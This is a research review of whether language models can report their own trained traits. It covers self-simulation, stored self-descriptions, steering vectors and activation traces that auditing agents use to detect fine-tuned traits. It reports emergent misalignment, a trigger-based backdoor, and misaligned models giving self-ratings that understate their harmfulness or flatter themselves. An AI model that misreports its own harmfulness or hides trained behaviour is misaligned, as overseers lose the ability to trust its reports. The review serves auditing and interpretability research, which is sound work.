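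Their task may be hard to do by self-simulation. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. A question about this edit describes the new prompt without quoting it in full, so the network has to construct it internally. Simulating the removal of a hint may be easier, because later positions can ignore the hint's tokens.

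A model could also simulate itself and still predict its own behaviour no better than a close relative could. If a near-copy of the country-naming model receives the same hypothetical question, it processes the question with nearly the same weights, arrives at "Togo" and correctly predicts the original's answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that models explained others better the more similar they were. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found the same process causing errors. In one test, models predicted how a different, named model would respond to specific questions. Their predictions correlated at 0.28 with their own behaviour and only 0.21 with the named model's. Comparisons between models therefore test for privileged access, and a negative result does not rule out self-simulation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large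 Language Models* attributes positive results to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and does not take them as evidence that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

### From one answer to a general trait

A taste for risk is harder to report than the second letter of a country, because it is an average over many situations *s*:

T(θ) = average over *s* of π(risky option | *s*)

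Each self-simulation gives one term of this average. Suppose a model takes the risky option 95% of the time when money is at stake and 25% of the time when health is, and that both kinds of gamble are equally common. Its overall rate is 60%, but simulating one gamble about money would suggest a strong preference for risk, and simulating one about health would suggest the opposite. If each simulation produced a choice instead of a probability, the estimate would be imprecise even if the rate were 60% for every gamble. Its standard error would be 49 percentage points after one choice and still 10 after 25.

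Extreme traits are easier to report by self-simulation. A model that always takes the risky option could simulate any gamble and get the right answer. But the question "risk or safety?" does not include a gamble, so the network would have to come up with one internally. Each layer runs only once per token, so if the gamble first appears in a middle layer, the earlier layers cannot process it for that token, and these may include the layers that fine-tuning changed. A gamble quoted in the question goes through every layer.

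Blandfort and Pawar tested whether skill at predicting single answers carries over to general tendencies. They repeated the training of Binder and colleagues on four models, and then asked each one for rates of behaviour across situations. For example, one test concerned how often a model abandons a correct answer in a given school or university subject when the user disagrees. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance:

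| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before → after | Correlation for general rates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

They propose that a property of the next response exists in the activations that produce it, so training only has to connect that property to the report. But a rate across situations exists in the weights only as the policy itself and, they suggest, "is represented in no single forward pass". They call this an interpretation. They studied only the models' outputs, and a decoder trained on activations could test it.

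The difficulty probably goes beyond averaging across situations. Blandfort and Pawar also showed models the exact test questions and averaged the predictions for them. Across twelve model configurations without self-prediction training, the correlation reached only 0.24. Asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation of 0.28. If averaging were the only obstacle, training on single answers should have raised the scores on this version of the task, but Llama's rose only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.50, and Gemma's fell from 0.20 to 0.14. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model already runs each question when it reads it, and that the remaining difficulty is the random variation between its responses to the same question. In some tests, the model also saw only the beginning of a long interaction, which poses the same problem as predicting a story.

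### Writing the answers out

Binder and colleagues did not let models reason in text, because that would make the task much easier. A model that first writes "Togo" can read the second letter from its own output. Each written token also goes back in at the first layer, so the model is not limited to what it can compute in one forward pass. It can write a story and then name the main character, or invent 25 gambles, make a choice in each and count the risky ones.

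The count may still be wrong because later choices in the same text depend on earlier ones. A model that has just picked the risky option three times may continue the pattern. The gambles it invents may also differ from those it will be given. Blandfort and Pawar had models respond to newly generated scenarios and used the results to predict the models' behaviour on the original tests. The correlation averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 on a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

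A fresh conversation solves the first of these problems. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that a universal Turing machine can run any program, including itself, whereas a language model cannot run itself internally to check what it would output. The models it tested were poor at predicting their own responses. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets a model send the hypothetical prompt to a separate copy of itself through an API. The model then reads the copy's answer instead of estimating what it would have decided.

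An outsider can do all of this too. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in their task, anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt. Models also don't seem to interpret the results better than outsiders do. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own measured behaviour, the models' predictions of how they would behave in other situations had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same records. In a separate comparison, models predicted no better from their own records than from those of other models.

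## Reports drawn from a stored self-description

A model can name the capital of France by retrieving a stored fact, without simulating anything. Given the tokens "capital" and "France", MLP blocks add a component associated with Paris, attention carries it to the position of the answer, and unembedding gives "Paris" a high score. A model could answer a question about itself the same way. In a chat, "you" refers to the assistant, and the weights hold information about what the assistant is like. If that information includes an attitude to risk, the model can retrieve it to answer "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" even if the prompt doesn't describe a gamble and the model doesn't invent one.

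Recalling a stored self-description avoids the averaging that makes general traits hard to simulate, because the description can be general, such as "takes risks". But the recalled answer depends on what training happened to store, and nothing in the architecture keeps the stored description consistent with the model's policy.

By default, models seem to store a description of AI assistants in general. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would give way to users, it answered 0% for every academic subject, although its measured rate varied. Across all their models and tests, predictions made from a description of the situation correlated with behaviour at only 0.04. When models saw the exact test questions, their answers about themselves fitted their own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.25). The one consistent effect of the word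 "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than that of "capable AI agents in general".

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a case that may have the same cause. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered a question correctly with 623. Both predicted that adding a short piece of misinformation to the prompt would not change their answer, but with the misinformation added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini did so in all ten. The models could plausibly have learned that AI assistants are not easily misled, which would have been false of them here.

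### Descriptions taught outright

Models can learn some self-descriptions from text. Pretraining data already contain much writing about AI, and developers can add more. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

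The scores measure behaviour rather than self-reports, but they show a problem with checking self-reports against behaviour. A model may describe itself correctly because the text describing it came first and its behaviour changed to match. In that case, the agreement is not evidence that the model found out anything about itself.

Developers can also teach a model facts about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each of four models answered yes to different kinds of question about its own attitudes and conduct, then fine-tuned each model on its own results. Each training example contains several questions of one kind and the prompt "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The completion is the measured number, such as 83. The training greatly improved predictions for kinds of question left out of the training data, so the models had not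 just memorised a list of numbers. But it did not broadly improve performance on other evaluations, such as the one about giving way to users. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that fine-tuning can only install a "declarative lookup", an association between a family of questions and a rate.

### Descriptions that change as a by-product

The gambling experiment is one of three in Betley and colleagues' 2025 paper *Tell me about yourself*. In each, they fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, then asked the models about that behaviour in a new conversation that contained no examples. The other two behaviours were writing insecure code and playing Make Me Say, a word game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word that the model must not say. The user does not know that there is a game.

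*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) offers two possible explanations for a model describing itself correctly when it has no statement of the trait to repeat. The model may have some access to its tendency or, at a minimum, the training that made it choose risky options may also have made it call itself risk-seeking.

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated all three experiments on open models. With adapters on every layer, they obtained these results:

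| Trained behaviour | Model | Example question | Answers that fit the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | Which do you prefer: risk or safety? | 100% |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 82% |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | the same | 68% |

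They give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, but a related test on Qwen provides a rough baseline. With a steering vector learned from insecure code, only 10% or 11% of answers about risk fit the risk-seeking description, and vectors learned from risky choices did little better on questions about code (18% to 22%). The word game is probably the most impressive of the three, because a guess from the list of ten words would be right one time in ten. Other questions about the game gave no list and asked for the word's dictionary definition or a film with the word in its title. Wang and colleagues attribute the gambling result to a nearly constant vector that the adapter adds to the activations.

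Training a model to behave in a certain way does not always lead it to describe that behaviour accurately. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training prompts never mentioned a ban. For dishes outside the training set, the share of the model's ingredient lists that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked the model to list any ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. Before fine-tuning, the model named 0.48 of the five on average, and afterwards it named 0.16. A version rewarded for leaving the ingredients out, using reinforcement learning, named 0.07.

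The untrained model had no ban to report, so its higher score presumably reflects guesses about what a cook might leave out. A simple explanation for the trained models' low scores is that reporting the ban requires writing "garlic", which they had learned not to do. Agarwal found that the same suppression affected statements about other people. When asked what a professional chef would put in the dish, the untrained model included at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned model.

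The model did much better when the question was closer to the behaviour. Its answers about which ingredients it would use predicted with 87.8% accuracy whether each banned ingredient would be missing from its recipe, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often the model avoids that ingredient. Answering that question is almost the same as starting a recipe, so the model could do it by self-simulation. Agarwal also tried to teach the description directly by adding 20 questions whose answer named all five ingredients. The score on the original question stayed at 0.16. On a question that began by telling the model it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, the share of answers naming at least one of them rose from 19% to 43%. Whether a model reports a stored description can therefore depend on how the question is worded. These results come from one small model and one kind of task,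 and the test with 20 questions was run only once.

### Reporting the strength of a preference

"Risk-seeking" is a single familiar label, and a model could settle on it by luck. Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that are much harder to guess. They created 100 decision tasks, each with its own character: Macbeth is shopping for a condo, Thor for a refrigerator. Every option has five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random number from −100 to 100 that sets how much the character cares about it. These decision weights are unrelated to the network's own weights, and they never appear in the data on choices. The character picks the option with the higher total

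Σᵢ ωᵢoᵢ

where ωᵢ is the decision weight for attribute *i* and oᵢ is the option's value on it, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these. One that scores 1 on both is worth 80 − 40 = 40 to him, so he prefers it to one that scores 0 on both.

The models trained on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all. They then made another 5,000 choices, from which the researchers estimated the decision weights that each model was really using. These learned weights had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the random targets. In separate conversations, the models considered new pairs of options and reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without stating a choice. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten such reports for each character and compared them with the weights behind the choices:

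| Correlation between reported and actual decision weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row compares the original model's reports with the fine-tuned model's choices. Its values are close to zero, so common sense about what people want in a condo cannot explain the second row. For the third row, the researchers trained each model to give the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half. The training examples contained nothing about the test characters, so any extra information about them must have been in the network already, though part of the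 gain may come from learning to use the scale from −100 to 100.

The last two rows cover characters that were not in the training on choices, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The model relied on its existing ideas about these characters, and common sense could shape both its choices and its reports. The improvement matters more than the starting level because it extends to preferences that the researchers did not train into the model. For comparison, the highest correlation psychologists have found between people's reported and actual decision weights is about 0.80.

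The network could not produce these reports just by simulating a choice. Macbeth's preference for the first condo shows only that his two weights add up to more than zero, which is also true of 10 and 20, or of −5 and 90. The network could have read the decision weights from its activations while it compared the two options in the prompt, or it could have recalled a description, stored during fine-tuning, of Macbeth as someone who loves high ceilings and dislikes large rooms. Plunkett and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, and say that a disposition to report the weights accurately may be a side effect of training on the choices. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. One could test this by asking for the decision weights without showing any options. If the reports stayed as accurate, recall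 would be the more likely explanation.

### One character behind the choice and the description

The common-cause account is a simple possible explanation of all these results. It holds that a model's behavior and its reports about itself both come from the same stored description. Consider a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and two conversations with Spider-Man. In one, he has to decide whether to chase a thief or help an injured stranger. In the other, someone asks him what he values. The model predicts both replies from its stored description of Spider-Man, so his stated values will match his decision even though the model hasn't examined its own mind.

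A chat model may produce the assistant's words in much the same way, by drawing on a representation of the assistant as a character. If that representation includes "the assistant likes risk", the model will choose risky gambles and say it likes risk when asked. Fine-tuning on risky choices would then change the representation, and so the self-description too. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on scenes in which Spider-Man plans crimes would probably make him more villainous in its comic-book dialogue and its imitations of fan forums.

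The decision-weight experiment fits this account well because the models were describing Macbeth and Thor. The account also allows that training could lead a model to represent everyone, not just itself, as liking risk. Agarwal's recipes show this kind of spillover, since the model also stopped putting garlic in the chef's dishes. Asking risk-trained models about other people's attitudes to risk would show how much of their self-description is specific to themselves.

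On the opposing reading, the network examines its own tendencies through an internal process that responds to how strongly the model favours risky options, represents this as a fact about the model, and passes it on to the answer. Supporters can point out that training models to report their preferences improved their reports of preferences that the preference training had not instilled, as practice at a general skill would. But the common-cause account can also explain this if the training taught the models to express in numbers what they know about a character. To support the stronger claim, Singh and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the network of a separate process that represents the model's own states.

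The common-cause account also needs internal evidence. If one representation drives both choices and self-descriptions, changing it should change both. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tested this with steering vectors on four open models, using two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-takers or from broad personality profiles clearly shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but clearly shifted choices in none of 40. Vectors derived from the model's own choices shifted its choices in all 16 comparisons and had only weak, inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. Vectors derived from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" often shifted both. Removing surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, left these instruction-based vectors with only 32% of their effect on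 choices.

These results are evidence, though not conclusive, against a single representation that controls both what a model says about risk and the risks it takes. The vectors derived from choices kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers tried them on the other gambling task, so they may represent "turn over more cards" rather than a taste for risk. None of the models had been trained the way Betley and colleagues trained theirs. The results are also compatible with a weaker version of the common-cause account, in which the common cause is the training itself. Fine-tuning on risky choices could change two separate representations, one that affects choices and another that affects self-descriptions.

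If the model's behaviour changes again, a self-description that shares a representation with its choices should change too, as should one that comes from introspection. But if the description and the choices merely changed together during one round of training, the next round might change the choices without changing the description, leaving it out of date.

### When behaviour changes again

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Either can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

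After each stage, the models responded to 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The models also rated themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest. Some of the ratings were indirect: a prompt stated that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used. In this table, 0 is best and 1 is worst, and each cell gives the scores for the original, misaligned and realigned model:

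| Model and training data | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.69 → 0.06 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.02 → 0.67 → 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.65 → 0.14 |
| Full model, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.51 → 0.14 |
| Mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.09 → 0.35 → 0.23 |

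Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-descriptions track a model's actual state. That seems right for the full-size model but less so for the smaller ones. Correct trivia answers undid about a fifth of the increase in nano's harmfulness but about nine tenths of the increase in its self-rating, so an auditor who relied on the self-rating would have judged nano almost as safe as the original. The self-rating of the mini model trained on code erred in the opposite direction, staying the same while the model's harmfulness fell by about half of the earlier increase.

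Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring. The researchers generated ten replies to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one, so a model that is usually harmless could score badly even if it accurately described itself as harmless. That could explain nano's result on trivia, but it does not easily explain why mini's self-rating failed to improve. The simplest explanation is that further training can change the behaviour and the description by different amounts. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that describing oneself as misaligned may be just another learned behaviour.

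A description can also go out of date during the training that teaches it. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on their own measured answers, the training changed those answers. To measure the effect, they looked at each model's bias towards the word "yes": how much more often it endorses a behaviour when that means answering yes than when it means answering no. They compared the fine-tuned models' predictions of this bias with measurements from before and after the training:

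| Model | Original model's predictions and its own bias | Fine-tuned model's predictions and its new bias | Fine-tuned model's predictions and the old bias | Average change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

(All columns except the last are correlations.)

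Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes its old behaviour. That claim fits their figures for Qwen better than those for Llama. Qwen's predictions match its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions are closer to its new behaviour, even though its training examples described the old. Llama's behaviour may have moved towards its self-description, much as models came to behave like the AI in their pretraining documents.

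Predictions of single answers seem less likely to go out of date than a stored rate, which stays the same until training alters it. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make such predictions, and when its behaviour later changed, the predictions mostly changed to match.

A developer could measure the new behaviour and retrain the description, but this would change the behaviour again. The process settles only if each round of training changes the behaviour less than the one before. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed, and its description was nearly up to date after one round.

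## How a trained trait shifts activations on unrelated inputs

Fine-tuning on gambles can change a model's activations even on a paragraph of naval history that has nothing to do with gambles or the model. If this trace of the trait is the same on every input, it is also present when someone asks the model, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" It could then affect the answer without the model simulating a gamble or retrieving a description of itself.

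### What a rank-1 adapter adds

Whatever the input x, a rank-1 adapter with column *b* and row *a* changes a matrix's output only along *b*:

ΔW·x = *b*(*a*·x) = (*a*·x)*b*

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For any two inputs x and y on which the adapter has some effect,

cos((*a*·x)*b*, (*a*·y)*b*) = (*a*·x)(*a*·y) / (|*a*·x| |*a*·y|) = ±1

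The size of the change does depend on the input, and in the earlier two-by-two example it was zero. To see when it is nearly constant, let μ be the average input to the matrix over many texts, and split x into μ and the rest:

(*a*·x)*b* = (*a*·μ)*b* + (*a*·(x − μ))*b*

The first term is the same for every input, so it acts as a steering vector. If *a*·μ is 4 and the second term's coefficient stays between −1 and 1, the adapter adds between 3*b* and 5*b* for every input. If *a*·μ is 0, the additions vary in sign and average to zero. Activations do tend to share a component. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average from residual-stream vectors before comparing them, to reduce the shared component's influence.

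Training determines which term dominates. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters to produce a few unrelated words after a trigger such as "Norway", and included ordinary sentences so that the adapters would respond only to the trigger. The adapters fired on 97.7% of new prompts with the trigger and on 2.0% of control sentences. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained rank-1 adapters on worked solutions to reasoning problems. The value of *a*·x again varied with the content, with one adapter responding to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. In the gambling data, by contrast, every example rewards the risky choice and none rewards ordinary behaviour elsewhere, so nothing in training penalises a push that is always on.

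An adapter of rank *r* adds (*a*₁·x)*b*₁ + … + (*a*ᵣ·x)*b*ᵣ, which can point anywhere in the space spanned by the columns *b*₁, …, *b*ᵣ. With 64 perpendicular columns of equal length and random coefficients, the cosine between two changes would average about 0.1 in absolute value. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) suggests that the change may effectively have a rank well above *r*. The change at the output of a single adapted matrix can't exceed rank *r*, but it can after other adapters and nonlinear layers have acted.

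### Forty vectors from Gemma

Wang and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, so what an adapter added did not have to point in the same direction on every input. They put one adapter on the last matrix of a single MLP block in Gemma 3 12B. At layer 22, this single adapter was as effective as adapters on every layer at producing self-reports about risk. They then ran the model on a training example and on a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. At each of the last 20 tokens of both texts, they recorded what the adapter added to the block's output.

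That gave 40 vectors and 780 pairs. Nearly all the pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, including those with one vector from the gamble and one from the naval history. The same was true in two other tasks, where the model had to work out which city or numerical function a codename stood for.

Taking the absolute value removes the cosine's sign, so a push towards risk at one token and away from it at the next would also count as near-perfect agreement. Cosines also ignore length, so a tiny push on the Trafalgar passage would score as well as a large one. And one passage is a small sample of unrelated text.

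To explore what the direction might mean, Wang and colleagues then averaged the vectors and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix, a technique known as the logit lens, to find which tokens scored highest. For the model trained on safe choices, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "reductions", along with Chinese, Kannada and Russian words for reducing or lowering. "Clarinet" was also in the top ten, with almost the same score. Several neighbouring layers gave similarly recognisable words for both risk and safety. The vector for Tokyo's codename gave only fragments such as "teger" and "URI". Vectors from the function task were equally hard to interpret, yet adding them to the original model still helped it identify the function, so a direction can carry usable information without resembling any word.

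The strongest evidence comes from an experiment without an adapter. Wang and colleagues trained a single steering vector on the gambles and added it only at the last token before the answer. The vector's direction and length were fixed, so neither of the uncertainties about the cosines applies. On the questions about the model's own attitude to risk, the vector did at least as well as the adapters. Gemma's original weights were unchanged, so this one vector was enough to make the model both choose risky options and call itself risk-seeking.

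Their backdoor task shows that a constant shift does not always enable a model to report its trained behavior. The model had to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and avoid them otherwise. After training, both an adapter and a single steering vector produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples. But both scored below the original model on questions testing whether the model could report having a backdoor. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on the same task.

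Even a vector added on every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger, probably because the vector changes what the last token attends to. The last token's altered queries would make it attend to the trigger, when there is one, and so receive value vectors that happen to point towards risk. When Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. In this case, the constant part of the change would only direct attention and would not contain a representation of "risk" that a self-report could use.

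### One vector for each trait

Bozoukov and colleagues extended these tests to insecure code and the word game, using one rank-1 adapter on one layer. They also tried two kinds of fixed vector. One was the main direction of the change that the adapter made to activations, and the other came from direct training on the desired completions. The figures are the share of answers that fit the trained behaviour:

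| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction of the change | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 results are for the best layer in each task, which favours them slightly. Even so, a single vector accounts for nearly all of the rank-1 adapter's effect on self-reports. A single vector was not enough for the word game, where larger adapters did better, perhaps because the game involves a secret word and a way of playing as well as a general leaning.

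Bozoukov and colleagues then asked whether the vectors share a common "self-awareness" component. They trained the same Qwen model separately on risk and on insecure code, and compared three vectors from one version with three from the other. The nine cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and most were near zero. They conclude that each domain has its own representation.

Low similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because different directions can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function from five random starting points, those vectors also had low similarity to one another. In a further test, Bozoukov and colleagues removed from each risk vector its component along a code vector, and the risk reports barely changed. But even at a cosine of −0.27, this shortens the vector by less than 4%, so a large change was very unlikely.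 The better evidence is the earlier finding that vectors from one domain had little effect on self-reports in the other. If fine-tuning had switched on a general ability to introspect, a vector learned from risky choices should have helped the model to describe its code, so the vectors seem instead to supply the content of one particular answer.

### Is this recall in another form?

Recalling a stored self-description and applying a constant shift both add a vector to the residual stream, and at the position where the model answers "risk or safety?", it could be the same vector. The two explanations differ on other inputs. A stored description should enter the activations when the text is a question about the assistant, as "Paris" does when the text is a question about the capital of France. But the adapter's vector is present even while the model processes the Trafalgar passage, which has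 nothing to do with the assistant, so in this respect the shift is a third route from the weights to a report.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them in many different computations. Training on gambles finds a vector that activates the concept, which then affects everything that depends on it, including choices and self-descriptions. On this hypothesis, the vector carries less information than a description of the trait would, because it need not represent risk-seeking as the model's own. A question addressed to "you" already refers to the model, so the vector only has to add the concept of risk. A prompt about daring investments might push the activations in a similar direction, and later layers may be unable to distinguish the two effects.

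The vector would then cause both the choices and the self-report. Where a single vector fully accounts for both, they are more closely tied than a behaviour and a stored description of it, because deleting the vector removes both. The vector could also affect a stored self-description, in which case the two routes to the self-report would overlap.

A direction that drives behaviour does not always affect a model's self-reports. In the steering study of four open models, vectors derived from a model's choices changed its choices but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, see no intrinsic reason why the direction behind a behaviour should influence a self-report. They suggest that a model tends to answer general questions about itself as its character training taught it to, for example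 by describing itself as helpful and harmless, and that a single direction may not override those answers. Their argument rests on intuition, but it led them to train a self-report adapter that keeps the direction active while the model answers. "Risk or safety?" may be an easy case because character training provides no strong default answer to it.

### Traces in ordinary web text

The evidence so far comes from a few traits and one passage of naval history. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known trait, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one had gained a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

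Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the samples:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ of the fine-tuned model − hⱼ of the original)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves the constant part of the shift. The first few tokens are also a natural place to look for the shift, because the model has processed very little of the text at that point. Later positions generally carried less information about the training, but they still carried some.

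One way to interpret δ̄ is to insert it into a prompt that makes a model name the token a vector stands for. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. δ̄ can also be used as a steering vector. One Qwen model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with δ̄ added to its activations, it began recommending high-growth stocks.

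They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and its original. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. A similar agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. With no prompts and only the activation results, which came from a few tokens of irrelevant text, the first agent still reached 82%.

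Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by representing "cake" all the time. They tested this by replacing only the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along δ̄ with the original model's values:

h̃ = P·h(original) + (I − P)·h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / |δ̄|²

P keeps the component of a vector along δ̄ and discards the rest. After the replacement, three models trained on false facts predicted their fine-tuning documents less well. Two of them, from the Qwen and Llama families, predicted ordinary text better, as one would expect if a constant shift improves predictions on the training subject and worsens them elsewhere. The third, a Gemma model, predicted ordinary text slightly less well, but its activations had moved so far from the original model's that replacing them along other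 directions also worsened its predictions.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the shift, because a constant push towards cake now makes the model worse at predicting that text. Minder and colleagues trained models on the same 40,000 documents about a false fact, adding varying amounts of web text. One ordinary sample for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the level of the baseline. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the rough subject. With twice as much ordinary text as documents, steering with δ̄ had almost no recognisable effect in any of the three models, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction in the trace.

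Mixing ordinary chat data into the training of the models that gave bad advice did little to change their misaligned answers. It did weaken the constant shift in their activations on unrelated text, though the shift still helped the agent. The strength of the shift is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the trait.

### Traits with no earlier model to subtract

These results come from narrow fine-tuning, and most of them depend on subtracting the activations of a known original model from those of the fine-tuned one. One could object that they are weak evidence about the traits of an ordinary model, which form during pretraining or through long and varied later training.

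The evidence supports the first half of this objection. Minder and colleagues also compared three ordinary chat models with the pretrained models they came from, and found little or no readable trace of chat training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method matters when the trait is equally strong. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models a preference for Italian food, a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, or false beliefs about baking. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. Some models learned it through separate fine-tuning, and some by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Others learned it from altered examples in OLMo's own preference training, which is closer to how a real model acquires its habits.

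Within each group, the trait was much easier to find from activations on unrelated prompts in some models than in others. Building it into OLMo's own training often made it harder to find, and imitation usually made it much harder. These results come from four interpretation methods, so they are unlikely to be caused by a flaw in just one. All four could still have missed information that a better decoder would recover, and the models had only about a billion parameters.

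The second half of the objection is that a trait formed during pretraining, such as a taste for risk, has no clean baseline for comparison. An earlier checkpoint would lack the trait but also much else, and a separately pretrained model would probably use different coordinates. The finished model's average activation combines any constant push towards risk with everything else its activations have in common, and no subtraction can separate them.

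Some traces can still be detected when the baseline is a less similar model, or when there is no baseline. Minder and colleagues repeated their test on models trained on false facts, but subtracted the activations of the pretrained model instead of the chat model. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, full fine-tuning left such a strong trace that relevant words could be read from the activations without subtracting anything.

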